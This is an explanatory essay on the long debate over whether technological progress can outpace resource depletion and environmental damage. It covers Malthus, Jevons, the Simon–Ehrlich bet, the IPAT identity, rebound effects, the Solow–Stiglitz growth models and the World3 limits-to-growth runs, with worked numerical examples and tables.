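# Can technological progress outpace resource depletion and environmental damage?

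## What the question asks and how it is measured

The dispute over whether technological progress can outpace resource depletion and environmental damage is one of the oldest in economics, and biologists and engineers joined it long ago. Optimists argue that invention keeps expanding the supply of usable resources by making poorer deposits worth mining and providing substitutes for materials that become expensive. Pessimists reply that people are losing soils, fisheries and species faster than invention can compensate. A third argument is that more efficient technology makes a resource cheaper to use, so people often use more of it.

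In 1798 the English clergyman Thomas Malthus argued in his *Essay on Population* that population grows by a constant ratio and food only by a constant amount, so food shortages must always limit population. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons warned in *The Coal Question* that Britain's industrial growth could not last once its coal became costly to mine. *The Limits to Growth* (Meadows and colleagues, 1972) presented a computer model of the world that pointed towards economic and environmental collapse within a century if growth went on as before. In 1980 the biologist Paul Ehrlich bet the economist Julian Simon that five metals would cost more in ten years, and lost (*Ronald Bailey Picks Sides in the Wager*, Reason). The dispute has remained heated since Ehrlich's death, and a tribute to him in a leading scientific journal provoked the journalist Jerusalem Demsas to write *Paul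 Ehrlich was wrong about everything* (2026).

Malthus wrote that the earth's produce "may increase for ever" but that population would increase faster, although people tend to remember him as predicting a fixed limit. The dispute is still over which of two opposing trends is faster. *Economics of Natural Resource Scarcity* (Krautkraemer, 2005) describes a "race" between technological progress and diminishing returns, in which each extra unit of labour and machinery applied to a fixed stock of land or ore tends to yield less. Only measurement can show which is ahead, and the two camps have often measured different things.

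### Depletion and damage

Depletion means using up a stock, or harvesting a renewable one faster than it regrows. Environmental damage means harm to air, water, soil, climate or living things, and most of it falls on people who did not cause it. Burning coal does both, which is one reason the two are easy to confuse, but a remedy for one can worsen the other. A new oilfield relieves depletion, but burning its oil adds carbon dioxide to the air. *Decoupling natural resource use and environmental impacts from economic growth* (2011), a report by the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), notes that capturing carbon dioxide at a power station reduces the damage but takes energy, so the station burns more fuel for the same electricity.

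Depletion seldom empties a mine. Jevons called Britain's coal mines "literally inexhaustible", but he feared that coal would become expensive as miners went deeper for it. Copper shows how much physical depletion and economic scarcity can differ. Crawford, in *Predictions of resource scarcity have a fundamental flaw*, notes that the best ores held 12% copper or more in the 18th century and that typical grades had fallen below 1% by the end of the 20th. Miners now move about 16 times as much rock for each tonne of copper as in 1900, but they have also become about 16 times better at moving and processing it, and the price has stayed roughly flat.

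Market prices can leave out environmental damage. Krautkraemer describes how farmers diverted the rivers that fed the Aral Sea to irrigate crops, and 20 of the lake's 24 fish species disappeared. The crops had a market price, but it didn't account for the loss of the fish. Krautkraemer separates resource "commodities", such as copper, oil and timber, from resource "amenities", his word for what nature provides outside markets, including clean air, a stable climate and working ecosystems. He concedes that "amenities" is a weak name for things that keep people alive. Over the past seventy years, economists have shifted their attention from commodities to amenities. Barbier (2020), in *From Limits to Growth to Planetary Boundaries*, dates their concern with running out of materials to the 1950s through the 1970s, and their alarm about whole ecosystems and the climate to the years since 2000.

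### Three questions to ask of a resource

How well technology can make up for the loss of a resource depends a good deal on factors such as whether the resource has an owner and a price, whether it regrows, and whether something else can replace it.

Ownership matters because a mine owner who sells a tonne of ore today gives up the chance to sell it later. Economists call the value of that forgone sale the user cost. Krautkraemer explains that under the best extraction plan, the price equals the cost of extracting one more unit plus the user cost. If buyers expect a shortage, the user cost and the price both rise, and the higher price rewards anyone who explores, economises or invents a replacement. Open access, where anyone may use a resource and nobody can exclude others, removes this mechanism. A skipper who leaves a fish in open-access waters leaves it for another boat to catch, so no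 skipper has reason to count the user cost.

Because they regrow, forests and fish stocks can in principle yield for ever, but they can also fall so low that they do not recover. An ore body has no such threshold. Unlike fuel, which is gone once burnt, much of the metal people mine remains in use or in scrap, where recyclers can reach it.

Substitution means getting the same service from another material, machine or method. The economist John Krutilla argued in 1967 that technology is much better at replacing commodities than amenities, so amenities would become relatively more valuable over time. In a related point quoted by Barbier, the economist Partha Dasgupta says that ecosystems are capital assets, like roads and machines, but that their decline is often irreversible, people can rarely build a replacement, and they can collapse abruptly with little warning.

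The table applies the three questions to six cases.

| Resource | Does it have an owner and a price? | Does it regrow? | Can something else do its job? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | Yes | No, but recyclers can recover it | Often: aluminium in power lines, glass fibre in telephone networks |
| Oil | Yes | No, and burning destroys it | In cars, yes; in aircraft and chemicals, with more difficulty |
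| Topsoil | The land does; the soil has no separate price | Very slowly | Fertiliser replaces nutrients, but not the soil's depth or its hold on water |
| Ocean fish | Once landed; in the sea, often not | Yes, if enough remain | As food, largely; as part of the ocean's food web, hardly |
| A species | Usually not | Yes, until extinction | Some of its services, perhaps; the species itself, no |
| The atmosphere | No, apart from charges on emissions in some countries | It clears some pollutants in days; much carbon dioxide stays for centuries | No |

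Technology has the best record with copper and oil, even though they do not regrow. Fish do, but a fish stock under open access can be in far worse shape than a mineral deposit. An owner and a ready substitute seem to protect a resource better than its ability to regrow. The rows also interact, because the easier it is to find oil, the more carbon dioxide ends up in the atmosphere. Topsoil is an intermediate case. A farmer who owns the field has good reason to keep it fertile, but a year's erosion may cost too little to notice, and the silt ends up in someone else's river.

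### The impact identity

To move from single resources to a whole economy, most writers start from one equation:

impact = population × output per person × impact per unit of output

People usually write the equation as I = P × A × T, with A for affluence and T for technology, and call it IPAT. Around 1970 the biologist Barry Commoner was telling audiences that faulty technology deserved 95% of the blame for environmental problems, and he offered a version of the equation in support. Ehrlich and the physicist John Holdren rewrote it in its present form to argue against him. Holdren (2018) recalls in *A brief history of “IPAT”*, which he wrote in 1993, that their main objection was that the factors multiply. A dirtier technology does more harm in a large, rich society than in a small, poor one, so population and affluence matter even when neither is growing. Chertow (2000), in *The IPAT Equation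 and Its Variants*, traces how environmentalists later used the equation more hopefully, treating technology as a possible remedy as well as a cause of harm.

Economists call the last factor intensity, the resource used or the damage done per unit of economic output. Population times output per person is total output, so impact equals total output times intensity, and it falls only if intensity falls faster than output grows.

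Suppose output grows by 3% a year and intensity falls by 2%. Impact then grows by about 1% a year (1.03 × 0.98 = 1.0094) and reaches slightly more than 2.5 times its starting level in a century. By then each unit of output does 87% less harm than at the start, but there are 19 times as many units. If intensity fell by 4% a year instead of 2%, impact would shrink to about a third of its starting level over the same period.

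Holdren points out that the equation is true by definition and shows nothing about causes. He likens the discovery of Commoner's version to noticing that national income equals population times income per head. In practice, analysts measure impact, population and output and obtain T by division, so T also reflects changes that have little to do with technology, such as a shift in spending from steel to haircuts. Meadows reported a political objection from Patricia Hynes, that the equation leaves out whoever decides what to produce or profits from it. The three factors also influence one another, as Ehrlich and Holdren insisted from the beginning. This limit matters most here because a better technology can itself raise output.

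### Decoupling and rebound

Relative decoupling means that resource use or damage grows more slowly than output. Absolute decoupling means that resource use or damage falls while output grows. The economy with 3% growth and a 2% fall in intensity has achieved only relative decoupling. In 2011, UNEP found that relative decoupling was fairly common but absolute reductions in resource use were rare.

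Even absolute decoupling may not be enough. Carbon dioxide accumulates, so emissions that decline by 1% a year still add to what is already in the air. A fleet that lands fewer fish each year may still take more than the stock can replace. A country can also reduce its own mining and smelting by importing the metal instead. International trade in materials grew from 5.4 billion tonnes in 1970 to 19 billion in 2005, and UNEP warns that this trade obscures who is responsible for using them.

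Efficiency is a narrower idea than intensity. It is the useful service obtained per unit of a resource, such as kilometres per litre of petrol. An engineer can measure it on a test bench, but the bench cannot show how far the owner will drive. The rebound effect is the share of the expected saving that extra use takes back. Stern (2020), in *How Large is the Economy-Wide Rebound Effect?*, writes it as

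R = 1 − actual saving / potential saving

A more efficient car might be expected to use 5% less fuel over a year. If its owner drives more because driving is now cheaper, and fuel use falls by only 2%, then R = 1 − 2/5, a rebound of 60%. A rebound of 100% would cancel the whole saving. If fuel use rose by 1%, the actual saving would be −1% and the rebound 120%. Economists call a rebound above 100% backfire, or the Jevons paradox, after Jevons's argument about coal. Rebound can also be negative, when use falls by more than the efficiency gain alone would suggest.

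The extra driving is a direct rebound. Rebounds can also be indirect. The owner may spend the money saved on a flight, or cheaper transport may lower the cost of other goods so that firms produce more of them. Stern calls the total the economy-wide rebound. It is much harder to estimate because the effects spread through markets with no obvious connection to cars.

Decoupling is measured by comparing one year with another, whereas measuring rebound means comparing what happened with what would have happened without the efficiency gain. Nobody can observe the latter, so a rise in national energy use does not prove backfire, because population or incomes may have grown for reasons unrelated to efficiency. A fall does not disprove it either, because a recession or a fuel tax could have reduced use at the same time.

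### What "outpace" could mean

Some people take "outpace" to mean that materials get cheaper. Technology has done well by this measure, and Krautkraemer's review of the evidence on commodities largely supports this view. Simon's bet on metal prices used the same measure.

A stricter meaning is that total damage falls. Cheap materials are no evidence of that, and may even add to the damage. During the 20th century, by UNEP's figures, extraction of construction materials grew 34-fold, ores and minerals 27-fold, fossil fuels 12-fold and biomass 3.6-fold, while most of these materials became cheaper. Tonnage is only a rough guide to harm, since a tonne of mercury is far more dangerous than a tonne of gravel. But Krautkraemer, who also considered the environmental evidence, concludes that environmental amenities have become scarcer and doubts that technology alone can reverse this.

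Crawford instead takes human well-being as the standard and wants to sustain growth and progress, not any particular resource or way of producing things. On this view, people can lose a good deal of nature and still be better off if what they gain is worth more to them. That depends on how far the gains can replace what was lost. Some economists deny that they always can. Barbier describes their position, "strong sustainability", as a demand that each generation preserve unique environments and species for the next, because no amount of other wealth would make up for their loss.

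Meadows and colleagues combined several of these tests in a model that linked population, farming, industry, natural resources and pollution, so that success with one could still end in failure through another. That helps to explain why losing the bet moved Ehrlich so little. Meadows reported that Ehrlich said it meant nothing and compared Simon to a man who has jumped off the Empire State Building and remarks on the way down how well things are going. Simon's claim was about prices over ten years, so the price of tin in 1990 could not settle whether the collapse Ehrlich expected would still come.

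## The optimist case that knowledge creates resources

Simon based his optimism on an argument about scarcity as well as on ten years of metal prices. In *The Amazing Theory of Raw-Material Scarcity*, the first chapter of *The Ultimate Resource 2* (1996), he argues that few people want copper for its own sake. They want things it helps provide, such as a phone call or a hot bath, and they care what those cost. Simon concludes that the amount of metal in the ground makes no difference to a consumer, and that the sensible measure of scarcity is a material's price compared with wages or other goods.

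If people want services, what counts as a resource depends on what they know how to do. Crawford quotes the physicist David Deutsch, who points out in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that before people learned to make fire, some must have died of cold while lying on top of the fuel that could have saved them. Crawford argues that there are no natural resources, because every resource is a product of knowledge. Iron ore is useless to anyone who cannot smelt it, and sand became far more valuable once engineers could turn it into computer chips.

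Simon went further, concluding that resources are not finite in any meaningful economic sense. According to the economics website Econlib, he objected that "finite" is a word from mathematics, where two end points define a line. Nobody can mark the end points of what people may one day use, he argued, because they may find materials beyond the earth. That seems to stretch the word, because a limit can exist even if nobody knows where it is. Crawford grants that infinite growth on a finite planet is impossible, but thinks the limit is too distant to affect any decision today. Both men are in effect claiming that people find new ways of meeting their needs faster than they use up the old ones.

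### From expected scarcity to new supply

When traders expect a copper shortage, they buy copper now to sell later, which raises the price before any runs out. The higher price makes it worthwhile for miners to explore and to work poor deposits they had left alone. It also gives manufacturers a reason to use thinner wire, scrap dealers a reason to recover metal they used to ignore, and engineers a reason to look for substitutes. These responses add supply or reduce demand, so the price comes down again.

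Simon thought a resource's price would often end up lower after a shortage than before it, because a better mining method or a cheaper substitute remains available once the shortage has passed. In his second chapter, *Why Are Material-Technical Resource Forecasts So Often Wrong?*, he says that heavy use raises later prices by removing the best ore, but also lowers them by encouraging exploration and invention. By his own account, he was guessing that exploration and invention usually have the larger effect, and only the historical record can support that guess.

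The economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen doubted that markets could take account of people not yet born. In a comment printed in *Scarcity and Growth Reconsidered* (Smith, 1979), he imagined bidding for the *Mona Lisa* against only a neighbour who hated Renaissance painting. He might get it for a few dollars. Future generations cannot bid for oil either, so its price does not reflect what it would be worth to them. Joseph Stiglitz had argued that distant demand still affects the present price, because each owner of an oilfield expects to sell to a later owner, who expects to sell to another. Georgescu-Roegen replied that owners look ahead thirty years at most. The chain of sales works only if each owner guesses well what the next will pay, so prices probably reflect a shortage ten years away fairly well and one a century away poorly.

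### Why reserves grow as people use them

Many forecasts of exhaustion divide a mineral's known reserves by yearly use. But reserves are only the deposits already found that companies could mine at a profit with current prices and methods. Simon's second chapter compares them to a shop's stock, which the manager uses to decide when to reorder and which often grows as sales grow. A mining company that already has decades of ore has little reason to pay for finding more.

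Simon cites figures showing that the United States had copper reserves equal to 40 years of production in 1934 and 57 years in 1974. Over the same period, lead went from 15–20 years to 87, and zinc from 15–20 to 61. Oil has a similar history. Crawford recounts that in 1909 the US Geological Survey expected domestic oil output to reach zero about 1935 if production kept growing as it had, and that the agency repeated the forecast for almost twenty years. In 2024, American output reached a record 4.8 billion barrels.

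Far more metal lies in the ground than reserve figures indicate. Simon reports that the U.S. Geological Survey estimated miners could ultimately recover one ten-thousandth of the metal in the top kilometre of the earth's surface, and he expected that fraction to rise as mining improved. But growing reserves show only that searching for metal has remained worthwhile, not how much is left or what the last of it will cost.

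### Copper, lamp oil and fertiliser

In 1924 the geologist Ira Joralemon predicted, as Crawford relates, that the world's copper would last barely twenty years and that electrical civilisation would then "dwindle and die". Instead, the sixteenfold improvement in handling rock since 1900 has made up for poorer ores and kept copper's price roughly level relative to other goods. That improvement averages about 2.3% a year over 120 years. Had it been 1.3%, and had the cost of handling rock set the price, copper would now cost more than three times as much. Technology has therefore only roughly kept pace with declining ores, and that took continual improvement. Copper has become much cheaper relative to wages, which have risen a great deal.

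In two older cases, people replaced the material altogether. They once lit their lamps with whale oil, but whales could not multiply fast enough to meet demand. Kerosene, refined from petroleum, did the same job from a much larger source. Farmers fertilised their fields with guano, the droppings of seabirds, and as natural fertilisers neared exhaustion, chemists looked for a synthetic one. Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch developed a way to combine nitrogen from the air with hydrogen to make ammonia. Crawford sees in such cases a general shift from animal and plant materials, which are hard to scale up, to far more abundant minerals. Both changes relieved depletion, but they also tied lighting and food production to fossil fuels, since ammonia plants mostly get their hydrogen from natural gas.

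Fertiliser also shows the limits of substitution. Guano contains both phosphorus and nitrogen, but the Haber–Bosch process supplies only nitrogen. In his second chapter, Simon quotes H. E. Goeller and the physicist Alvin Weinberg, whose principle of "infinite" substitutability holds that society could live on nearly inexhaustible materials such as glass, cement, iron and aluminium with little loss of living standards, as long as it had affordable energy. They made exceptions for phosphorus, a few trace elements that crops need, and fossil fuels. No other element can replace phosphorus in living cells, so here the optimists have to rely on the size of the deposits, which Crawford puts at more than 1,000 times annual use.

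### Simon's rule for forecasting

In his first chapter, Simon recommends forecasting a mineral's future cost by extrapolating its past costs. He contrasts this with what he called the engineer's method, which estimates the known stock and subtracts projected use. The forecaster first asks whether there is any convincing reason to think the future will differ from the past, going back as far as the data allow. If there is none, the forecaster looks for an explanation of the trend, then extends the trend if the explanation is solid, or if there is no explanation but the data are overwhelming. Simon likened this to a restaurant chain estimating the cost of its next hamburger shop from the last few it built. He also said that most people forecasting a racehorse's speed would rather see its past results than a vet's report on its bones.

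His example of the engineer's method going wrong is a 1976 forecast of the price of mercury. The scientist Earl Cook combined a recent price rise with the idea that the earth holds a finite amount of the metal, and projected that the price would climb steeply. It almost immediately resumed its long decline.

Stiglitz conceded in Smith's volume that when forecasters extrapolate, everything depends on what they hold constant. If oil use keeps growing at its average rate and the known stock stays fixed, the outlook is bad, but if discoveries keep growing at their past rate, it is much better. Georgescu-Roegen objected that someone who watched a single man until he was thirty might conclude that he would never develop hardened arteries. Doctors know better because they have seen millions of people grow old, but nobody has watched another civilisation use up its planet. Georgescu-Roegen suspected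 that a century of rapid growth had come from a mineral bonanza that would not recur.

Simon answered that the trend already reflected both the move to poorer ores and improving technology, and that technology seemed to be speeding up. On that view, extending the old trend is if anything too cautious. For metals, his rule has done better than the engineer's. But the forecaster must still decide what counts as a convincing reason to expect a break in the trend, and much of the disagreement between the two sides is about that. The rule also needs a long record of costs, which nobody has for a stable climate or a coral reef.

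### What the growth models require

Simon argued from history, whereas Stiglitz and the economist Robert Solow worked out in 1974 the conditions under which an economy could live indefinitely on a shrinking resource. Solow said he took up the subject because he had been "suckered into reading *The Limits to Growth*" and wanted to know what economic theory implied about it (quoted in Couix 2019, *Natural Resources in the Theory of Production*). Stiglitz (1974), in *Growth with Exhaustible Natural Resources*, named three forces that could offset a limited supply: technical change, the replacement of resources by capital (machines, buildings and other equipment), and returns to scale.

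Both used a formula that economists call a Cobb–Douglas production function:

Q = e^(λt) × K^α × R^β × L^γ, with α + β + γ = 1

Q is output, K is capital, R is the amount of the resource used each year and L is labour. λ is the yearly rate of technical progress, and t is time. The exponent on each input gives the percentage by which output rises when that input increases by 1%. In competitive markets, it is also the share of national income that goes to the input's owners. Output is zero without the resource, but enough extra capital can make up for any cut that leaves some of the resource in use.

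Solow proved that, with a constant population and no technical progress (λ = 0), people could keep consumption constant forever if capital's share of output (α) exceeded the resource's (β). If the shares are 30% and 5%, an economy needs only 12% more capital to maintain output when the resource flow halves. With the shares reversed, it would need 64 times as much capital, and no economy could save fast enough to offset the decline for long.

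Stiglitz let the population grow at a rate of n a year and added technical progress. As Couix gives the result, consumption per person can stay constant if

λ / n > β

so the rate of technical progress, divided by the rate of population growth, must exceed the resource's share of output. At exact equality the resource flow could never decline, and a finite stock would run out.

Suppose a resource has a 5% share, the population grows by 1% a year, and the stock equals 100 years of present use. If people use 1% less each year, the stock lasts forever, because 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100. Capital and labour, both growing by 1%, raise output by 0.95% a year, and the shrinking resource flow lowers it by 0.05%. Output therefore grows by 0.9% a year, and technical progress has to add another 0.1% to match population growth. With a resource share of 25%, it would have to add 0.5%. Stiglitz's condition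 requires less technical progress, 0.05% a year for the 5% share, but it guarantees only that some constant level of consumption is possible, which may be lower than today's.

Much of the optimists' confidence comes from how small these numbers are. But in this example, output per tonne of the resource has to rise about sevenfold over a century and about 22,000-fold over five centuries. The Cobb–Douglas formula makes this possible because it sets no limit on output per tonne.

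That property depends on how easily capital can replace the resource. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. In a Cobb–Douglas function it equals one. The table shows output at other elasticities, as a percentage of its starting level, if the resource starts with a 5% share and its flow falls while capital, labour and technology stay the same.

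| Elasticity of substitution | Flow cut by half | Flow cut by 95% | Flow cut by 99% | No resource at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97 | 92 | 91 | 90 |
| 1 (Cobb–Douglas) | 97 | 86 | 79 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 95 | 51 | 17 | 0 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, output can never exceed 20 times the resource flow (counting each as 1 at the start), however many machines people build. A finite stock can then produce only a finite total output, so it cannot sustain a constant annual output forever. Hamilton's *Sustainable Development, the Hartwick Rule and Optimal Growth* gives the general result that consumption declines if the elasticity is below one.

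Resource-saving technical progress can sustain output at any elasticity of substitution. If each tonne of a resource produces 1% more every year, a constant population can use 1% less every year without losing output. Progress that saves only labour or capital does not help once the resource is what limits output.

Past data are a poor guide to which row of the table describes the world, because the three economies look almost alike until the resource has nearly gone. Couix notes that Solow and Stiglitz relied on 1972 estimates by William Nordhaus and James Tobin, which put the elasticities above one. Stiglitz accepted in Smith's volume that the elasticity matters as the flow approaches zero, but he had one suggestive piece of evidence from land. If substitution were very difficult, a resource that became scarcer should take a growing share of income, yet land's share had fallen from as much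 as 50% to far less while the number of people per hectare rose. Either easy substitution or technical progress could explain the fall.

### Can capital replace the matter it works on?

Georgescu-Roegen called the idea of unlimited substitution a "conjuring trick". In Smith's volume, he distinguished the materials used in production from the workers and machines that transform them. For example, a better oven can waste less dough, but it cannot supply the flour. He added that machines are also made of materials, so accumulating capital endlessly would soon exhaust the resource.

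Georgescu-Roegen's point about machines is weaker than it seems. Couix observes that in the models, all new capital already comes from output produced with the resource, and the mathematics still works. The distinction between materials and the agents that work on them is a stronger objection, but mainly for goods whose design doesn't change. Georgescu-Roegen conceded that a new design may provide the same service with less matter or energy. He insisted that this also had a limit, but didn't show where it was.

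His former student Herman Daly revived the argument in 1997. By Solow and Stiglitz's reasoning, Daly wrote, a cook could make a cake a thousand times bigger with no extra ingredients by stirring faster and using larger bowls and ovens. Costanza (1997), in *Answering Georgescu-Roegen*, explains that the journal *Ecological Economics* regarded Daly's paper as almost a direct challenge and a good opportunity for Solow and Stiglitz to respond to long-standing criticism.

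Stiglitz (1997), in *Georgescu-Roegen versus Solow/Stiglitz*, answered that economists write such models as if they ran to infinity but use them to think about the next 50 or 60 years. He argued that over that period, more precise machines made from plentiful materials can reduce the waste of scarce materials. He also measured output by the value of the services it provides, pointing out that a drinks can used far less aluminium than it had a few years earlier and that a pocket calculator weighing a few ounces had replaced many pounds of calculating machinery.

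Several critics thought the 50-year horizon was an excuse made up for the occasion. Couix agrees, because Solow's 1974 paper had treated exponential population growth as an inappropriate assumption on the time-scale of finite resources, which implies a much longer view. Stiglitz, however, had already set aside "very long-run problems", including those arising from thermodynamics, in his 1979 chapter. And over 60 years, the worked example above needs output per tonne to rise only 3.3-fold, which is easy to believe given the examples of drinks cans and calculators.

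Solow replied that the entropy law, the principle that useful energy always degrades into heat too diffuse to do work, had no immediate practical importance for modelling "a brief instant of time in a small corner of the universe". Daly retorted that nobody can burn the same lump of coal twice. Daly was right that the law matters for everyday engineering, but that doesn't imply a ceiling on economic value. Conservation of mass limits how many kilograms of cake a kilogram of ingredients can make, but not what people will pay for the cake or for a piece of software. Robert Ayres, himself an ecological economist, argued that with reuse, repair and recycling there is no finite upper limit to the services a given material can provide. Couix concludes that neither side proved its claim, and that seems right for the indefinite future.

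Solow also wrote in 1997 that replacing non-renewable resources with renewable ones was "the essence of the matter", although neither 1974 model contains a renewable resource. By 2009 he thought it more sensible to study the move to a "backstop technology", which can take over when the exhaustible resource becomes too expensive. His examples were solar energy, wind and biofuels. That brought him closer to Georgescu-Roegen, who had written in 1979 that the question of the day was whether people would discover new energy sources they could use safely. Georgescu-Roegen suspected, though, that the scarcity of matter might prove more critical in the end.

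## The pessimist case that living systems cannot be replaced

Georgescu-Roegen and many other pessimists of the 1970s worried mainly about minerals. Their successors worry more about living systems, such as forests, fisheries and soils, which renew themselves if people leave enough of them intact. The early predictions about food and metals failed several public tests. Claims about living systems are harder to test, but these systems mostly lack the prices that steer people away from a scarce metal.

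### Ehrlich's famine forecasts

In 1971 Ehrlich and Holdren wrote that a population growing in a finite environment sooner or later meets a limit, whether of humans, bacteria on a culture dish, fruit flies in a jar or buffalo on a prairie. Marian Tupy and Gale Pooley, who quote the passage in Cato Unbound, the Cato Institute's online journal, say Ehrlich lost his bet with Simon because he reasoned about people as he would about any other animal.

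Ehrlich opened *The Population Bomb* (1968) by declaring that the battle to feed humanity was lost. He wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, whatever emergency programmes governments began. He also thought that India could not possibly feed 200 million more people by 1980. Famines in Bangladesh, Ethiopia and elsewhere killed far fewer people in the 1970s than he had forecast, and India added 200 million people by the early 1980s without the catastrophe he expected. New crop varieties, fertiliser and irrigation had raised harvests. Crawford reports that the world's cereal yields have doubled since 1972, while farmland has grown by less than 10%.

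The ecological economist Giorgos Kallis concedes in Cato Unbound that Ehrlich was wrong about shortages and famines, but says that "the problem now is not scarcity, but damage". He jokes that trusting the optimists on climate because Simon won his bet is like asking someone who predicted the basketball champions of 1985 to name the winner of the 2024 election. However, the record of Ehrlich's side also gives little reason to trust its next forecast.

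Partha Dasgupta, who led a review of the economics of biodiversity for the British Treasury, has a better answer. *Human Impact on the Biosphere* (Dasgupta, 2021), a chapter of that review, separates two kinds of benefit from nature. "Provisioning goods" are things people harvest, such as food, timber and fibres. "Regulating and maintenance services" are processes that keep the harvest coming, such as pollination, soil formation and the breakdown of waste. People have obtained more of the goods in recent decades, partly by turning forests and grasslands into farms, while the services have shrunk. Fertiliser that helped to prevent famine also washes into rivers and coastal waters, where it can leave too little oxygen for fish.

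Pessimists argue that a record harvest can coincide with ecological decline and may even contribute to it, so the absence of the famines Ehrlich predicted does not refute their case. It is still evidence against his method, which left out invention. Once pessimists stop treating hunger or high prices as the test, they need to say what evidence would show them to be wrong.

### Why prices may give no warning

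When copper runs short, its price rises and people respond. Nobody charges for pollination or flood protection, so no price rises when they decline. The Royal Society's *The Economics of Biodiversity* gives the high seas as an example. Ships cross them, fleets fish them and many countries dump waste in them without charge. Governments also subsidise the use of nature by about $4 trillion to $6 trillion a year, or 5–7% of world output.

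Dasgupta thinks ending subsidies would solve only part of the problem. Fish, rivers, insects and air move about, so people often cannot establish private or communal property rights over them. A farmer who plants flowers for bees cannot stop the bees from pollinating a neighbour's orchard.

Markets cope best with gradual scarcity, but living systems can pass thresholds and collapse abruptly. The failure of one can also cause others to fail. Dasgupta compares ecosystem services to the parts of a car, which is not roadworthy without brake pads, however good its engine is. He admits the comparison is too strict, since ecosystems tolerate some loss, but he thinks weakening one service far enough will eventually weaken the rest.

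Some losses are permanent on any human timescale. British peatlands have been forming for more than 10,000 years. Conservation workers can limit further damage by blocking drains to keep water in the hills, but they cannot quickly replace the lost peat. There is so far no comparable repair for an extinct species.

Technology can help repair living systems. Biologists in American Samoa found that transplanted heat-tolerant corals survived bleaching better than less tolerant local ones. But technology also makes people better at harvesting these systems. Dasgupta attributes much of the post-war progress in sonar and fishing gear to the fact that fish beyond national waters are free to whoever catches them. Loggers have likewise used modern machinery to clear rainforest because governments let them do so cheaply.

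That explains why the optimists' mechanism can work for copper but fail for cod. Inventors work on what is profitable, and where the harvest is free and nobody pays to repair the damage, the profit is in better harvesting equipment. However, this argument is more about laws and incentives than about the limits of invention, since a fishing quota or a charge on pollution would change what inventors find worth doing.

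### How World3 produces overshoot

*The Limits to Growth* still gave a good deal of space to metals. Meadows and colleagues calculated how long known reserves would last if use kept growing exponentially:

years left = ln(r × s + 1) / r

Here, s is the number of years the reserves would last at constant use, r is the yearly growth in use, and ln is the natural logarithm. Chromium reserves that would last 420 years at constant use would last only 95 years if use grew 2.6% a year, and reserves five times as large would last 154 years. With growing use, copper would last 21 years, or 48 years with five times the reserves. Both of those periods have passed, and mines are still producing copper.

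Meadows and colleagues warned that the real outcome would depend on much more than this formula includes. They also ran a fuller model of chromium in which mining technology improved exponentially, costs rose as ores became poorer, and users switched to other metals. In that model, mining ended after 125 years, and doubling the reserves extended it only to 145 years. Even a large discovery delays depletion only briefly if use keeps growing exponentially.

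In the "business as usual" run of World3, the model behind the book's main conclusions, industry must put more and more of its capital into extracting poorer resources. That leaves less for farming, health services and replacing worn-out machinery, so production falls, followed by population. World3's creators call this pattern overshoot and collapse. *Beyond the Limits* (Meadows, Meadows and Randers, 1992) describes the model as combining growth in population and capital with environmental limits and delays before people feel the effects of their actions.

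The longer people take to respond to overuse of a living resource, the more they eventually have to cut back. Suppose use grows by 3% a year and people respond only 20 years after it passes the level the resource can sustain. Use will by then be 81% above that level. If overuse also lowers the sustainable level by 1% a year, use will be 2.2 times what the resource can still support, and people will have to cut it by 55%. With a delay of only five years and no decline in the sustainable level, use would exceed that level by 16%. Faster growth in use also makes the eventual cut deeper. Technology can help by detecting damage earlier, as well as by reducing it.

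Pollution was already a worry in 1972. When the modellers doubled the resources in World3, the simulated world still collapsed, but from pollution. Herrington (2021), in *Update to limits to growth*, recounts that by about 1990 fossil fuels had proved more plentiful than the standard run assumed. Jørgen Randers, who co-wrote the book, then proposed that pollution, especially greenhouse gases, would end growth before resource shortages did. The table gives the four runs that Herrington compared with real data.

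| Run | Assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Historical patterns continue | Collapse from resource depletion |
| Business as usual 2 | As above, with twice the non-renewable resources | Collapse from pollution |
| Comprehensive technology | Twice the resources, with exceptionally fast invention and adoption | Rising technology costs cause declines, but no collapse |
| Stabilised world | The same technology, with smaller families and a deliberate limit on industrial output | Population levels off and welfare stays high |

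### Does the model leave out progress?

Crawford objects that World3 treated technology as a set of one-time changes, such as a single cut in pollution per unit of output, when real improvements accumulate. If output grows by 3% a year, that growth cancels out a one-off cut of three-quarters in pollution per unit after 47 years, so a model that allows only one-off cuts more or less guarantees that growth will eventually outweigh them. If pollution per unit instead falls by 4% every year, total pollution declines for as long as that continues.

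In the 1970s, Solow and others made the related complaint that World3 had no prices, so a shortage could not prompt anyone to find a substitute. Solow also expected pollution to bring regulation and higher taxes. Herrington answers that taxes still do not cover the full social cost of pollution and depletion. That is a fair reply about pollution but a weak one about metals.

The modellers replied that their books also included runs with technology improving much faster than in the past, and that they made these assumptions more generous in 2004. Even then, output and welfare declined unless people also changed their values and policies. This is a considerable concession, because in the comprehensive-technology run, fast enough progress turns a collapse into a decline, and the decline happens because the technology becomes expensive. Finding out whether clean technology gets more expensive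 or cheaper as people use more of it requires evidence from the real world, not from World3.

Some of the book's statements about the near future now look mistaken. Crawford notes that it forecast a desperate land shortage before 2000 if land use per person and population growth stayed as they were, but higher yields reduced the land needed per person. The book also said the population was unlikely to rise much above 8 billion without a higher death rate. It passed 8 billion in 2022, with a death rate about 40% below that of 1972. But the common claim that the book predicted exhaustion by 1990 is false. Herrington points out that the reversals in all its published runs come after 2000.

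### What the data comparisons found

The Australian researcher Graham Turner compared three of the 1972 runs with world data in 2008, 2012 and 2014, and each time business as usual matched best. Herrington repeated the comparison using the 2004 version of the model, ten variables and the four runs in the table. She counted a run as the closest match for a variable only if its latest value was also within about 20% of the real one, its recent rate of change within about 50%, and its average error since 1990 within about 20%.

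The run with doubled resources and the comprehensive-technology run replaced business as usual as the closest matches. In both, growth in welfare, food and industrial output stops within a decade or so of 2020, but only the doubled-resources run then collapses. The stabilised-world run was the weakest match.

These results are weaker evidence about the future than the headlines suggested. The four runs differ much more after 2020 than before it, and Herrington's data ended between 2015 and 2020. She notes that even the worst-fitting run was often not far off. A model can match fifty years of rising population and output and still be wrong about what ends the rise.

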